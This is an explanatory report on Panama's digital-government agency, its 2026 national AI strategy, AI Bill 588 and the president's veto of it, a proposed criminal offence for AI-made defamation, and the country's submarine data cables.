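# Panama's digital agenda, AI legislation and role as a data-cable hub

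## Who makes digital and AI policy in Panama, and what have they planned?

Panama is a Central American country of about 4.5 million people whose canal joins the Atlantic to the Pacific. It uses the US dollar alongside its own currency, the balboa, which is worth one dollar, and its economy depends largely on shipping, logistics and banking. Several submarine data cables also land there, and since about 2020 its governments have been trying to use that position to build a digital industry and, more recently, an AI industry.

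Two public bodies do most of the planning. The Autoridad Nacional para la Innovación Gubernamental (AIG) runs digital government, which covers online procedures and the state's networks and computer security. Hundreds of thousands of people use its services. The Secretaría Nacional de Ciencia, Tecnología e Innovación (SENACYT) funds research and scholarships. It also commissioned the National AI Strategy, which was mostly a list of things to create when the cabinet approved it on 11 August 2026.

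### AIG and the digital agenda

Law 65 of 2009 created AIG to plan, coordinate and supervise the use of information technology across the public sector. Adolfo Fábrega heads the agency. He had worked in technology and software for 20 years when President-elect José Raúl Mulino chose him, according to Panamá América's *Mulino nomina a Adolfo Fábrega como administrador de la AIG*. The National Assembly's credentials committee ratified him on 28 August 2024, the daily La Prensa reported. Luis Oliva, a former head of the agency, was in provisional detention in mid-2026. Anti-corruption prosecutors allege that he cannot justify the origin of $937,000, according to La Prensa.

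AIG works from "digital agendas", the government's plans for putting public services and administration online. The agenda for 2014–2019 was called Panama 4.0. The *Digital Government Review of Panama*, published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, praised the agenda's vision and AIG's strong leadership, but said such leadership "is not sufficient". It called on Panama to go beyond technical implementation, design services as digital from the start and protect citizens' digital rights.

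Later plans moved some way in that direction, at least on paper. Agenda Digital 2020, subtitled "the road to a digital citizen", promised to include underserved communities, according to Digital Watch's *Panama's Agenda Digital 2020*. Digital Watch's *Panama's National Cybersecurity Strategy 2021-2024* describes a strategy, coordinated by AIG, that put privacy and fundamental rights in its first pillar. The targets since Mulino took office in July 2024 come from Fábrega's own statements, and it is unclear which published document, if any, sets them.

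Fábrega's main product is Panamá Conecta, a website and phone app that AIG built in-house. It opened on 17 June 2025 with procedures from nine agencies, and Fábrega expected more than 100 procedures within twelve months, according to Hernández's *Panamá Conecta habilita trámites en línea, como pagos de becas del Ifarhu*. Two months after the launch, the platform had 16 services and had handled nearly 850,000 transactions. By then Fábrega was talking about offering 385 priority services in the longer run and placing Panama among the world's 40 most digitalised countries by 2027, up from somewhere between 50th and 70th. Those figures come from a law firm's summary of an interview, Pardini & Asociados' *AIG administrator projects Panama among the 40 most digitalized countries* (2025).

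The twelve months ran out in June 2026. The government's annual report came out a month later, and it has plenty of numbers about Panamá Conecta but no count of the procedures on it. So an outsider cannot tell from the report whether AIG reached 100. The numbers that Gobierno de Panamá's *Segundo año* (2026) does contain suggest heavy use of a few services:

| Measure, July 2025 to July 2026 report | Figure |
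| --- | --- |
| Digital police records (certificates of criminal record) | 1,416,481, for more than 668,000 people |
| Vehicles and boats on the fuel-subsidy register | more than 62,000 |
| Subsidised fuel transactions in the scheme's first month | more than 1 million |
| Digital procedures "with complete traceability" | 55,543 |
| Active users | more than 650,000 |
| Returning users in the busiest months | up to 100,000 |

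The last two rows seem inconsistent, and many of the 650,000 accounts described as "active" are probably not used much. Still, a million fuel transactions in a month shows real use, and getting a police record used to require going in person and waiting in line.

AIG also reports 6,491 connected state sites, 37% fewer network faults, and a new training institute that taught 6,000 officials in the first half of 2026. Fábrega puts the saving from renegotiated internet contracts at $195 million over five years. The World Bank approved $60 million for a single land information platform, according to Gobierno de Panamá. Decisiones Panamá describes an Inter-American Development Bank programme meant to make dealings with public offices cheaper and the digital environment safer.

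Progress on data exchange between agencies is harder to measure. Panama has a national "interoperability bus", a shared channel through which one agency can query another's records, but the annual report does not give the number of agencies that use it. Fábrega wants to spare citizens from giving the same information to several offices. Some links exist; the land authority, for example, reports digital integration with the public registry and the tax office. But *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial de Panamá*, the AI strategy by Van Hentenryck and Brown, calls for making the bus mandatory in every government entity and still names fragmented data as a main barrier to AI in the public sector.

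The digital driving licence is delayed for a different reason. AIG has finished its part. It tested the tool and connected it to the police, who need to check that a licence on a phone is genuine. The transit authority sets the launch date, and Fábrega expected the launch within weeks, according to Newsroom Panama's *AIG Confirms the Project is Ready for Launch*. The government announced the project in 2025, and in mid-2026 La Prensa reported that the licence still had no launch date.

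The government had to move faster on cybersecurity. Attackers hit several public bodies in 2026, including the commerce ministry's Panamá Emprende platform. Fábrega called the impact low but said that AIG was investigating a pattern of long intrusions into state servers. The agency had recently opened the state's first monitoring centre, which Newsroom Panama covered in *The Panamanian Government Creates its First Cyber Monitoring Center*, and it put protective software on more than 500,000 state devices. It then set the first mandatory minimum security controls for public institutions and gave the institutions 30 days to show how well protected they were. The government's July report has no figures on compliance.

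### How AI became SENACYT's subject

SENACYT was probably given AI policy because the strategy puts economic development first and much of what it proposes, such as scholarships, research centres and technology funding, is work SENACYT already does. SENACYT was also carrying out a national semiconductor strategy, according to Gobierno de Panamá, and the AI plan borrows from it. AIG would have been the natural choice if the government had seen AI mainly as a tool for the state. This reasoning is inferred from the documents and is not an official explanation.

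SENACYT commissioned the strategy and developed it with the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech). Franklin Morales led the project. The team reviewed other countries' plans, held workshops, interviewed leaders in government, industry and universities, and ran a national survey. Van Hentenryck and Brown report more than 6,700 respondents, while Morales's slides in *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* give 6,464 and the government's annual report gives "more than 6,400". The difference is small and may come from incomplete answers or different cut-off dates. A bigger limitation is that the strategy does not explain how the team found respondents, so the survey is better evidence of public interest than of national opinion.

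SENACYT launched the strategy on 30 July 2026. The cabinet approved it twelve days later through Resolution 75, which appeared in Gaceta Oficial *No. 30592 A* (2026) on 18 August. The strategy runs from 2026 to 2036, with a review every three years.

It has six pillars. The first is infrastructure, which covers electricity, connections and computing. The second, human capital, would add computational thinking to maths and science lessons from primary school, without a separate AI class. It would also pay for master's and doctoral study abroad and offer seed money or job placement to those who return. The third covers data, security and protection. The fourth, governance and ethics, covers the new institutions and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials with some rules temporarily relaxed. The fifth covers investment, start-ups and foreign alliances. The sixth covers the use of AI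 in nine sectors, from logistics to construction, where the government would mostly leave the choices to companies. Examples include software that identifies risky containers for customs and a live digital model of the canal, ports and railway that predicts congestion.

### Who would do what

| Body | Job under the strategy | Status in August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National Commission on Critical and Emerging Technologies, led by the Presidency | Sets high-level policy, coordinates ministries, proposes AI governance guidelines | Treated as existing |
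| AI Subcommission | Follows the technology, updates risk classes, helps oversee implementation | Named on SENACYT's slides |
| INIAA, an institute of applied AI | Runs pilot projects, incubates start-ups, connects researchers with firms | Proposed |
| AIG | Keeps digital government, the government cloud and data exchange | Existing |
| ANTAI, the transparency authority | Supervises personal data in AI systems | Existing, but needs legal changes for new functions |
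| SENACYT | Hosts an AI risk observatory, launches a start-up fund, helps run the implementation unit | Existing, with new tasks |

INIAA, the Instituto Nacional de IA Aplicada, is the main new institution. Van Hentenryck and Brown describe it as an engine of execution and explicitly rule out a regulatory role. It would be a public-interest association under SENACYT, a legal form that Panama already uses for research centres such as INDICASAT. This form would let INIAA pay market salaries and buy equipment faster than a ministry can. Its board would include companies and universities as well as the government. It would employ software engineers to build prototypes, and a "venture studio" would give start-ups seed money, mentoring and legal help. Working groups for each industry would choose which uses of AI to pursue.

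AIG keeps a larger role in AI policy than the table suggests. The plan includes a public register of every AI system the government uses and a government AI board under a state chief AI officer, who would sit in AIG. Morales also mentions a separate AI strategy for the government itself, led by AIG. A different agency would produce the national AI strategy, an arrangement that can work if the two agencies cooperate.

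Because INIAA has no regulatory role, it is hard to see who would stop a bad system. The strategy's main safeguard is an ethical impact assessment for systems that affect life, liberty or essential services, such as sentencing algorithms or medical triage. People would learn when a decision about them relied on AI, and could ask for an explanation and have a human review the result. Vendors would have to disclose where their training data came from and show that they tested for bias against Panamanians. These duties are substantial, but Van Hentenryck and Brown name no body to approve or reject an assessment and no penalty for skipping one. The wording is also unsettled. Under the strategy, high-impact systems that the government buys *must* pass an assessment, but one of SENACYT's slides uses "could" instead.

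Panama already has a data protection law, Law 81 of 2019, which Executive Decree 285 of 2021 implements. It gives people the right to access, correct and delete their personal data and to object to its use. The Autoridad Nacional de Transparencia y Acceso a la Información (ANTAI) supervises it. The strategy presents the law as a selling point for foreign investors and says citizens should be able to find out whether someone is training a model on their data, and to opt out.

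They also concede that ANTAI needs more money, staff skills and legal authority to supervise AI. Giving it any new function would require changes to Law 81 and its decree. So the "strict application" of data rights to AI promised in the strategy depends partly on amendments that the Assembly would have to pass.

### AI safety research and the risk observatory

Van Hentenryck and Brown want Panama to become a regional leader in AI safety research. Panamanian researchers would work with Georgia Tech and other universities to study how AI models fail in tropical regions and emerging economies. Their example is medical AI that performs worse because its training data left out people like the patients it is used on. This is a sensible niche for a small country that imports its models, since foreign developers have little reason to test for such failures. The proposal doesn't cover the questions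 that safety researchers at the big AI companies work on, such as whether very capable systems will stay under human control.

The AI risk observatory would track safety trends abroad and incidents of algorithmic harm in Panama, and report every year to legislators and regulators. A second body, the National AI Observatory, would measure AI adoption and its economic effects, though the strategy does not specify who would host it. A proposed national cybersecurity institute would watch for attacks on Panamanian AI models and work with the electoral tribunal against deepfakes. A team of ethical hackers would test critical infrastructure. The most concrete safety rule is for the power grid, where AI would at first only advise and forecast. It could not replace conventional protection and control systems until there is enough evidence that it is safe.

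The observatory would be reporting largely on projects run by its own parent institution, SENACYT. The strategy places it there to keep it independent of the bodies that carry out AI projects, but INIAA, which is meant to carry out most of them, would also belong to SENACYT. SENACYT would also help run the implementation unit and launch the start-up fund. ANTAI or a university might have been a more independent host, though either would have needed new money and staff.

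The research plan has no budget, no number of researchers and no starting date.

### Money, deadlines and the size of the gap

The same is true of nearly everything else in the strategy. Van Hentenryck and Brown list where the money should come from, but give no amounts: direct budget allocations to SENACYT, universities and training institutes; a fund that matches private investment in start-ups; loans and cooperation from development banks; and a dedicated budget line for computing credits. There are a few numerical goals, but the clearest is only something to "consider": at least 40% women and girls, and at least 30% rural or indigenous people, in the programmes that receive funding.

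A separate implementation plan is supposed to name a responsible institution for each activity and set out a timetable with deadlines and indicators. The strategy describes this plan but does not include it. Without it, the public can check the strategy against little more than its ten-year term and three-year reviews.

The promised gains are much more precise than the costs. One of Morales's slides puts the opportunity for Panama at an estimated $6 billion a year, and another gives a range of 1% to 7% of extra GDP. Panama's economy is roughly $90 billion a year, so $6 billion is close to the top of SENACYT's range.

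The same documents put Panama's spending on research and development at about 0.16% of GDP. In a $90 billion economy, that is roughly $145 million a year for all fields of science. Local engineers, data scientists and AI specialists are scarce, and the strategy identifies talent, not technology, as the biggest constraint. According to Morales's slides, the country has no high-performance computing. The vision is nonetheless for Panama to become Latin America's "trusted hub" for AI innovation and capture a disproportionate share of the region's gains.

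This gap is somewhat smaller than it looks because the strategy drops the most expensive goal. It says Panama need not compete in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and should apply existing AI to fields it knows, such as logistics, finance and tropical farming. That takes far less money but still requires trained people, and a child who starts primary school under the new curriculum in 2027 will not have finished secondary school when the strategy expires. In the meantime, the plan relies on scholarships, short technical courses and visiting foreign experts. The scholarships will only help if graduates return to jobs that use what they learned.

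The AI strategy responds to the objection that its plans will add bureaucracy by stating that INIAA will not duplicate existing powers and that the cybersecurity institute will build on existing bodies. Even so, it includes at least six new bodies: INIAA, the cybersecurity institute, two observatories, the government AI board and the implementation unit. The OECD criticized Panama 4.0 because one well-led agency could not carry out a digital transformation alone. The AI strategy addresses that criticism by spreading the work across agencies, but every result then depends on agencies that share tasks and do not yet have budgets for them.

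## What would Panama's AI bill do, and why did the president send it back?

A cabinet resolution can direct ministries, but rules that bind companies generally need a law. The National Assembly passed an AI bill, Bill 588, on 19 August 2026, eight days after the cabinet approved the AI strategy by resolution. President Mulino returned the bill in September, objecting to ten articles as inadvisable and to one of those as unconstitutional too. It was still not law on 12 November, according to La Prensa's *‘Sandboxes’, territorialidad y competencias* (2026).

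### How a proposal becomes law

Deputies and citizens can file a draft bill (*anteproyecto*), which cannot advance until one of the Assembly's committees adopts it. It then becomes a bill (*proyecto*) with a new number. Ministers can file a bill directly if the cabinet permits it.

A bill goes through three debates, which must fall on different days. The first takes place in committee, where any deputy can propose changes in writing but only committee members vote on them, under the Assembly rules in *Resolución 27 de 2009* (2009). The full Assembly goes through the articles in the second debate and votes on the whole text in the third. The president then has 30 working days to sign the bill or return it with objections, and if he misses the deadline he has to sign.

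A bill can wait a long time between debates. Asamblea Nacional's *Acta en la primera legislatura del tercer periodo de sesiones ordinarias* (2026) lists more than 100 bills on the agenda for 13 August 2026. Bill 27, on openness in public administration, and Bill 588, 17th on the list, were both still waiting for their second debate. Bill 588 passed its third only six days later, probably helped by government support. Eduardo Ortega Barría, the head of SENACYT, had promoted the planned law in July in Día Día's *Panamá busca montarse a la ola de la IA y tecnologías avanzadas*, an interview by the news agency EFE.

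### The drafts before Bill 588

Citizens filed the earliest of these drafts, no. 014, on 6 July 2023. It had the broad title Asamblea Nacional's *Que regula la inteligencia artificial en la República* (2023) and went to the education committee. Four months later deputy Marylin Vallarino filed no. 149, Asamblea Nacional's *Ley de promoción e inversión en inteligencia artificial* (2023), which aimed to attract AI investment and went to the commerce committee. Neither became law. The bill number is blank on both cover sheets, so no committee had adopted either draft when the Assembly issued the sheets. A new Assembly took office in July 2024.

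Deputies discussed another draft, no. 162, in March 2025, but it is unclear what happened to it. Drafts and bills have separate numbering, so this draft is different from Bill 162, which is about the economic empowerment of Indigenous women.

By late 2025 the legislature had one bill to regulate AI and two drafts, according to González (2025) of the University of Panama. Bill 588 is probably newer than all three, because the lower-numbered Bill 549 approves an agreement that Panama signed in December 2025. González was worried about AI replacing journalists and wanted universities and professional associations to take part in the consultations.

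### What Bill 588 covers

According to its full title, the bill establishes the "adaptive governance" of AI in Panama. Its stated aims are to protect fundamental rights, preserve the integrity of decision-making and encourage responsible innovation. Under Article 2, the law would apply to AI systems that significantly influence decisions affecting people's rights, opportunities, access to services, treatment or well-being, La Prensa reports.

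This test depends on what a system is used for, whatever its technology. Software that ranks job applicants or helps a hospital decide whom to treat first would fall under the law, while a spam filter normally would not. The word "significantly" is harder to apply. If an official reads an AI-generated score and nearly always follows it, the system surely influences the decision, even though a human signs off on it. If the official looks at the score only occasionally, the answer is less obvious, and the agency applying the law would have to draw a line.

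The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the bill as based on risk and evidence. Laws of this type impose heavier duties on systems that could do serious harm. The bill also includes mechanisms for changing the rules as the technology develops, which is what "adaptive" refers to. This fits the preference in *Estrategia Nacional de IA* (2026) for avoiding excessive bureaucracy.

The firm's summary mentions "safeguards" but does not list them. It also leaves out the rights of people affected by a decision, the authority in charge and the penalties. How strict the law would be depends mostly on those details, because a duty to explain a decision would have little effect if nobody could fine a company for ignoring it.

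### A loan application under the bill

Suppose a bank in Panama City rents credit-scoring software from a company abroad. The bank sends an applicant's details to the company's servers, gets back a low score, and refuses her loan because of it.

The system clearly meets the first part of the Article 2 test because it decides whether she gets access to a service. She and the bank are both in Panama, so it seems the law should cover the bank's use of the score. The foreign company is a harder case. It built the model, knows which data went into it, and may be the only one able to find out why her score was low. If the law applies only to the bank, the bank may have to explain a result it does not understand. It could demand the information from its supplier by contract, but a small Panamanian bank may have little bargaining power over a large foreign company.

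The bank might also want to start making small loans to people with no credit history, using their phone-payment records to score them. The normal rules for a loan file require documents that these customers don't have, so the bank could apply for a place in a regulatory sandbox.

Britain's financial regulator opened the best-known early sandbox in 2016. In a typical sandbox, a firm explains what it wants to test and which rules get in the way. The regulator chooses which rules to relax, sets a time limit, often caps the number of customers, and monitors the results. When the trial ends, the firm goes back to the ordinary rules or drops the product, and the regulator may decide that a rule needs changing. Sandboxes appeal to countries like Panama because officials can learn about a product before they write permanent rules for it. Customers in the trial carry some of the risk, so it matters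 a lot which protections the regulator can suspend.

### Why Mulino returned it

Panamanian law allows the president to object to a provision as either *inexequible* (unconstitutional) or *inconveniente* (lawful but unwise, ineffective or impractical). He objected to Article 15, which creates the sandboxes, on both grounds, so the ten articles he called inadvisable probably include it.

Article 15 would let authorities temporarily relax "administrative, technical or procedural" rules. Mulino objects that the article does not specify which ones. It also does not limit authorities to rules they have the legal power to vary. If the article covered duties set directly by statute, an agency could suspend part of a law without clear permission from the Assembly.

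In the bank's case, the banking regulator may have written the rule on loan documents itself. If so, it can relax that rule for six months without raising a constitutional problem. But the applicant's right to see and correct her personal data comes from Law 81, the data protection law, which the Assembly passed. An agency that suspended that right, even briefly and with good intentions, would be overriding the legislature.

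Deputy Jorge Bloise defends the bill by replying that "the law sets the limits". He seems to mean that agencies would stay within existing law anyway. The wording of Article 15 gives him some support, since a right to see one's data is hardly an administrative or technical rule. But statutes also contain procedural rules, such as deadlines for answering a complaint, and Article 15 as Mulino describes it does not exclude them. The objection therefore looks right, but deputies could easily meet it by adding a sentence that restricts sandboxes to rules the agency itself issued. If they want agencies to be able to suspend parts of statutes as well, they can list those parts in the bill.

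Mulino argues that Article 2 does not define precisely enough where the law applies, and that companies would be unsure how it fits with Panama's existing territorial rules for electronic documents, electronic signatures and online commerce. He also points to a gap for systems run from abroad that have effects in Panama. The foreign scoring company's system would fall into this gap. Because Panama imports most of its AI, the law would be unclear about most of the systems it is supposed to govern.

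The European Union's AI Act deals with this by covering a foreign provider if people use its system's output inside the EU, and Panama could copy that rule. Enforcing it would be harder, because a company with no office or assets in Panama can ignore a Panamanian fine. Mulino is particularly concerned about foreign systems that use copyrighted works. That is a real dispute for chatbots and image generators, but it is a bit odd as an example here because Article 2 is about decisions that affect people, and a credit score has little to do with copyright.

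The third dispute in La Prensa's headline is over *competencias*, the division of powers between public bodies. Mulino also objected to Articles 6 and 7, which may be where this problem lies. Powers could overlap at the bank, for example. The banking regulator already supervises it, and ANTAI supervises its use of personal data. If the bill gave a third body power over the scoring system, one agency could approve the model while another ordered the bank to stop using it. Giving each industry's existing regulator the final decision would avoid this, but it would spread scarce AI expertise over many offices.

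Bloise also proposes a one-year adjustment period, which would give a bank time to renegotiate its contract with the scoring company and agencies time to hire people. It would not solve the problem with Article 15, because agencies would still lack the power to suspend a statute.

The veto does not show special hostility to regulating AI. Mulino returned eight bills on 28 and 29 September alone, objecting to one of them in full (Paz, 2026, *Presidente Mulino objeta ocho proyectos de ley en solo dos días*). A year earlier he had used the same constitutional power against a bill on compulsory car insurance (Presidencia de Panamá, 2025, *Nota No. 548-2025-AL*). His science secretary, Ortega Barría, still speaks well of Bill 588, telling La Prensa that it was an important step towards a modern and flexible framework.

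### What the Assembly can do next

Under the Constitution, a bill goes back to third debate if the president rejects all of it, and to second debate if he rejects only part. In second debate, deputies may consider only his objections. Overriding him takes a two-thirds majority, which is 48 of the Assembly's 71 members.

| Outcome in the Assembly | What follows |
| --- | --- |
| At least 48 deputies insist on articles he called inadvisable | The president must sign and cannot object again |
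| At least 48 deputies insist on Article 15, which he called unconstitutional | He sends it to the Supreme Court, and must sign if the Court upholds it |
| Fewer than 48 deputies vote for the bill | The bill is rejected |

The most sensible option is to accept the president's objections and rewrite the articles. The Constitution is less clear about how many votes that takes, but read literally, it seems to require two-thirds, or 48 votes, for this too. A corrected text should reach that number more easily than the original would, since the government wants an AI law.

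The limit on what deputies may consider could be an obstacle to Bloise's extra year. If one of the ten disputed articles deals with when the law takes effect, they can add the year there. Otherwise, adding it risks a new complaint about procedure.

That risk has a precedent in Bill 697, which the Assembly passed on 28 April 2022. The bill would have allowed crypto-assets such as bitcoin as an optional means of payment. President Laurentino Cortizo partially vetoed it in June. Among other things, he objected to Article 8, on paying taxes in crypto-assets, because public bodies might have to accept them, according to Día Día's *Presidente de Panamá veta proyecto de ley sobre uso de criptoactivos*. The sponsor, independent deputy Gabriel Silva, called the veto a lost opportunity to create jobs and attract investment.

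The deputies approved the crypto bill again. In January 2023 Cortizo took it to the Supreme Court, arguing that two articles violated the separation of powers and that the Assembly had followed the wrong procedure after his veto. The Court declared the bill unenforceable later that year, leaving Panama without a crypto law. This gives the deputies a fairly clear reason to fix Article 15 of Bill 588 and keep their other changes close to the objections.

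The procedure may also change. Deputies passed a reform of the Assembly's internal rules in 2026, and Mulino vetoed nine of its articles in September, according to Panamá América's *Mulino veta proyecto de jubilados y nueve artículos del reglamento* (2026). Internal rules cannot lower the two-thirds threshold because the Constitution sets it.

None of this is likely to happen before the new year. The Assembly's ordinary session ended on 31 October and the next one begins on 2 January 2027, so an earlier vote would need an extraordinary session.

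### Draft bill 51 and the critics of officials

In July 2026, Deputy Dana Castañeda, who presided over the Assembly in 2024–25, presented a separate proposal, draft bill 51, according to Canto's *Inteligencia Artificial llega a la Asamblea*. The bill would change the Penal Code to punish people who misuse AI to create false publications meant to destroy someone's honour and reputation, according to Panamá América's *Presentan propuesta legislativa para frenar el uso indebido de la inteligencia artificial* (2026). The maximum sentence would be seven years in prison.

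Castañeda's draft has almost nothing in common with Bill 588. A bank whose software wrongly refuses a loan would commit no crime under the draft. Bill 588 would not cover a student who makes a fake video of a mayor, because the student is not running a system that makes decisions about people's rights.

Castañeda wants to punish people who use AI to make unauthorised content that damages someone's reputation. A convincing fake recording now takes minutes to make and can reach thousands of people before the victim hears of it. A denial or a lawsuit comes late, and the person who made the recording may be unable to pay damages.

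The draft quickly drew criticism, as Chávez reports in *Proyecto de Ley que busca penalizar contenidos con IA genera reacciones*. One objection is that it would remove a protection for people who criticise officials. Panama's Penal Code already punishes insult and slander, with up to 18 months in prison for slander through the media. But when the offended person is a senior or elected official, the critic faces no criminal penalty, though the official can still sue for damages. A new AI offence without that exception would let a minister seek a prison sentence over an AI video, which he could not do over a newspaper column.

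A prosecutor could argue that the offence covers satire. An AI-generated cartoon of a deputy stuffing banknotes into a suitcase is false, and its author may well want to damage the deputy's reputation, even though most viewers will understand it as a joke about corruption. The possibility of seven years in prison would discourage people from publishing even if no court ever convicted anyone.

It's also hard to see why the tool should matter so much. Someone who accuses a neighbour of theft in a typed post risks far less than someone who does so with an AI-generated image, though the neighbour may suffer equally. A narrower offence could cover realistic fakes presented as genuine, whatever the software, and keep the exception for criticism of officials. It would still cover the fake recording but not the cartoon.

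On 26 August the proposal was still a draft bill awaiting debate, according to Gómez Villegas (2026) in *Asamblea de Panamá debatirá penas por uso malicioso de inteligencia artificial*. A committee had to adopt it before the first of its three debates.

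## Do the submarine cables make Panama a computing hub?

The cables have not made Panama a computing hub so far. At least five submarine cable systems land in the country and companies are building or planning several more, which makes it a useful junction for data. But a cable landing is not in itself a particular reason to store or process data there. The Panama Digital Gateway, the country's best-documented data centre, has up to 3.5 megawatts (MW) of power, enough for fewer than 30 racks of modern AI chips.

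### How data crosses the isthmus

Data travelling from Ecuador to Florida can cross Panama on land. A submarine cable in the Pacific brings it to a landing station, the building where the cable comes ashore and joins networks on land. Fibre then carries it roughly 80 km to the Caribbean coast, where another submarine cable takes it north. BNamericas' *Spotlight* names four systems that cross Panama this way: South American Crossing (SAC), Pan-American Crossing (PAC), the Pacific Caribbean Cable System (PCCS) and the future CSN-1. PCCS lands at Balboa on the Pacific and María Chiquita on the Caribbean, according to Submarine Cable Map's *Pacific Caribbean Cable System (PCCS)*.

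A cable company without its own fibre in Panama can rent fibre across the country. Capacity Media's *Trans Ocean Network named landing partner in Panama CX subsea cable* reports that Ocean Networks, which planned a cable called Caribbean Express, signed a memorandum to lease station space and 18 fibre pairs from Trans Ocean Network. The pairs run between María Chiquita and Corozal, on the Pacific side, and each has one strand for each direction. Trans Ocean Network would collect rent whether or not anyone in Panama uses the data.

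Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel one kilometre of fibre. CSN-1 should run 4,500 km from Ecuador to Florida, so:

- one way: 4,500 × 5 = 22,500 microseconds, or 22.5 milliseconds
- there and back: 45 milliseconds, plus a little for equipment
- the land crossing's share of that round trip: about 0.8 milliseconds

Data from Ecuador can reach the Caribbean without passing through Panama. It can go over land to a cable on Colombia's Caribbean coast, or stay at sea and cross further north, for instance in Guatemala. A 500 km detour adds only 5 milliseconds to the round trip, so Panama saves little time over these routes. Its main attraction is the short land crossing, which leaves less fibre on land to maintain and repair.

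If a company in Ecuador uses a chatbot that runs in Florida, each message spends about 45 milliseconds in transit. If the chatbot runs in Panama, perhaps 1,300 km away by cable, that drops to 13 milliseconds. Nobody will notice the 32 milliseconds saved on an answer that takes several seconds to write. Online games and financial trading do benefit from a nearby server, and so does video, because a local copy of a popular film reduces traffic on the long-distance cable. These uses are decent reasons to put some servers in Panama, but weak reasons to put AI there. Training a model doesn't require nearby users.

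Data passing through Panama doesn't have to stop there, either. Equipment in the landing station relays the signal, and the company that owns the traffic chooses where to put its servers. Increasingly, that company is American. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon went from using 10% of the world's international submarine capacity to 71% in a decade, according to an Australian Strategic Policy Institute study cited in TelecomTV's *Google Cloud unveils three new subsea cables to connect the Americas*.

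### Which cables exist

| System | Date | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pan American | 1999 | Landed at Colón and Panama City; present status unclear |
| PAC | 2000 | Existing |
| SAC | 2000 | Existing |
| Maya-1 | 2000 | Existing |
| ARCOS | 2001 | Existing |
| PCCS | 2015 | Existing |
| Curie | 2020 | Main cable in service; Panama branch inactive in about 2024 |
| CSN-1 | Cabinet authorised concession in October 2025 | Planned |
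| TAM-1 | Landed in December 2025 | Service due in 2026 |
| Alisios | Google announced it in August 2026 | Planned, no date |
| Trans Ocean One | Cabinet authorised concession in October 2026 | Planned, probably the same system as Alisios |

Published counts of Panama's submarine cables differ mainly because of Curie, Google's cable from Chile to California. Analysys Mason's *Google's submarine cable investments in Panama* counts six cables and treats Curie as serving Panama since 2020. BNamericas lists the same six but says Curie's Panama branch was not yet active. Google had chosen Balboa as the landing point, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Google begins work Curie cables Panama branch*. An inactive branch carries no data, so five is the safer count for the time of the BNamericas list.

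The Pan American cable may also belong in the count, as INS Worldwide's *Pan American (PAN-AM)* lists two Panamanian landings for it. Counting landings instead of systems gives a higher number still, since PCCS alone has two. The FCC, the US communications regulator, included PAC, SAC, PCCS and TAM-1 in its 2026 list of cable licences, but a company can hold a licence for a cable that is not yet working, so official lists do not settle the count.

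The age of the cables probably matters more than their number. Submarine cables usually have a design life of about 25 years, and four of the five existing systems date from 2000 or 2001. They can keep working past that age, but old cables carry far less data than new ones and are harder to justify repairing. Some of the new construction will therefore replace capacity that Panama is about to lose.

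TAM-1 is the furthest along. It reached María Chiquita on 27 December 2025 (Cueto, 2026, *TAM-1 Subsea Cable Lands in Panama*) and will link Florida with Central America and the Caribbean over 7,000 km. The cable's owner developed its own landing station there and reportedly plans a capacity of up to 650 terabits per second (SSCC Samoa, *TAM-1 Subsea Cable Lands in Panama*).

María Chiquita has become a popular landing place for cables, which makes them easier to connect to each other but less safe. Ships' anchors are a common cause of cable damage, and ships gather off this coast to enter the canal. Panama's maritime authority conducts technical reviews and protects the cable zones to reduce the risk, according to Canto in *AMP supervisa cables submarinos que sostienen el tráfico de internet*.

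### Are Google's cable and Trans Ocean One the same?

On 11 August 2026 Google announced Americas Connect, a group of new and existing cables. One of the new systems, Alisios, will connect the Dominican Republic, Panama and Chile, according to *Expanding connectivity in the Americas* (Quigley, 2026). On the Pacific side, Google plans a ring between Chile and Panama and a link from Panama to the US West Coast. The Curie cable already joins Chile to California, so these Pacific routes probably depend on Curie's long-delayed branch to Panama.

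Two months later, on 13 October, Panama's cabinet authorised the finance ministry to sign a 20-year concession with Trans Ocean Submarine Cable, Corp. for a cable called Trans Ocean One, according to Panamá América's *Aprueban concesión por 20 años para el cable submarino Trans Ocean One* (2026). The system will have 16 fibre pairs. One part will run from María Chiquita to the Dominican Republic and the other from Panama City to Las Brisas de Santo Domingo in Chile, according to Inversor Latam's *Panamá concesionará cable submarino Trans Ocean One* (2026).

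These are very likely the same system, though neither Google nor the cabinet appears to have confirmed it. They connect the same three countries, and two separate developers would be unlikely to choose such an unusual route within two months of each other. The system's two parts would also explain why AIG, the government's digital authority, mentioned two Google cables in La Prensa's *Google conectará a Panamá con Chile y Dominicana* (2026), while Google named only Alisios.

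The different company name is only weak evidence against this, because cable owners often use a local company to hold permits. TAM-1's concession also went to a firm with a different name from the cable's brand. The name Trans Ocean Submarine Cable suggests a link to Trans Ocean Network, the company that rents out the land crossing, but doesn't prove common ownership.

A US or Chilean permit application for either cable could settle whether Alisios and Trans Ocean One are separate projects by naming the owner. Until then, it would be a mistake to count them as two gains for Panama.

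### Who pays, who owns and who benefits

Google wholly owns the existing cables in Americas Connect, according to TelecomTV. Google has not published a price, capacity or completion date for Alisios. Google Cloud says owning cables gives the company more security than the public internet and lets it plan for future demand.

The Panamanian state will receive $61,218.60 a year in rent for Trans Ocean One, or about $1.22 million over 20 years, Inversor Latam reports. Gaceta Oficial's *No. 30387-B* (2025) lists estimated total values of $1,238,522 for the earlier CSN-1 concession and $2,439,113 for TAM-1. If those totals are also rent over 20 years, the three cables together will bring in about $245,000 a year. By comparison, the Panama Canal pays the treasury more than $2 billion a year.

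Pardini & Asociados' *Panama boosts its digital transformation with new submarine telecommunications cables* (2025) describes CSN-1 and TAM-1 as a combined investment of more than $3.6 million. That figure is almost exactly the sum of the two concession values. It cannot be the cost of the cables, because a system thousands of kilometres long generally costs more than $100 million.

Panama gains more from the cables than the rent. Its internet providers may get cheaper capacity, and they will have more routes to fall back on when a cable breaks. Analysys Mason estimates that Curie raised the international capacity "potentially accessible" to Panama by over 30%. The increase was only potential because the branch was not working. How much Panamanians gain from a private cable depends on whether its owner sells capacity to local providers, and at what price.

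President Mulino welcomed Google's announcement, saying it fit Panama's "Digital Hub Initiative" and that the country would continue working with Google on other projects. But Quigley lists the cloud regions, Google's clusters of data centres, that the new routes will serve: Chile, Los Angeles, Las Vegas, South Carolina, Virginia and Madrid. None is in Panama, which in Google's plan is a junction for cables leading to data centres elsewhere.

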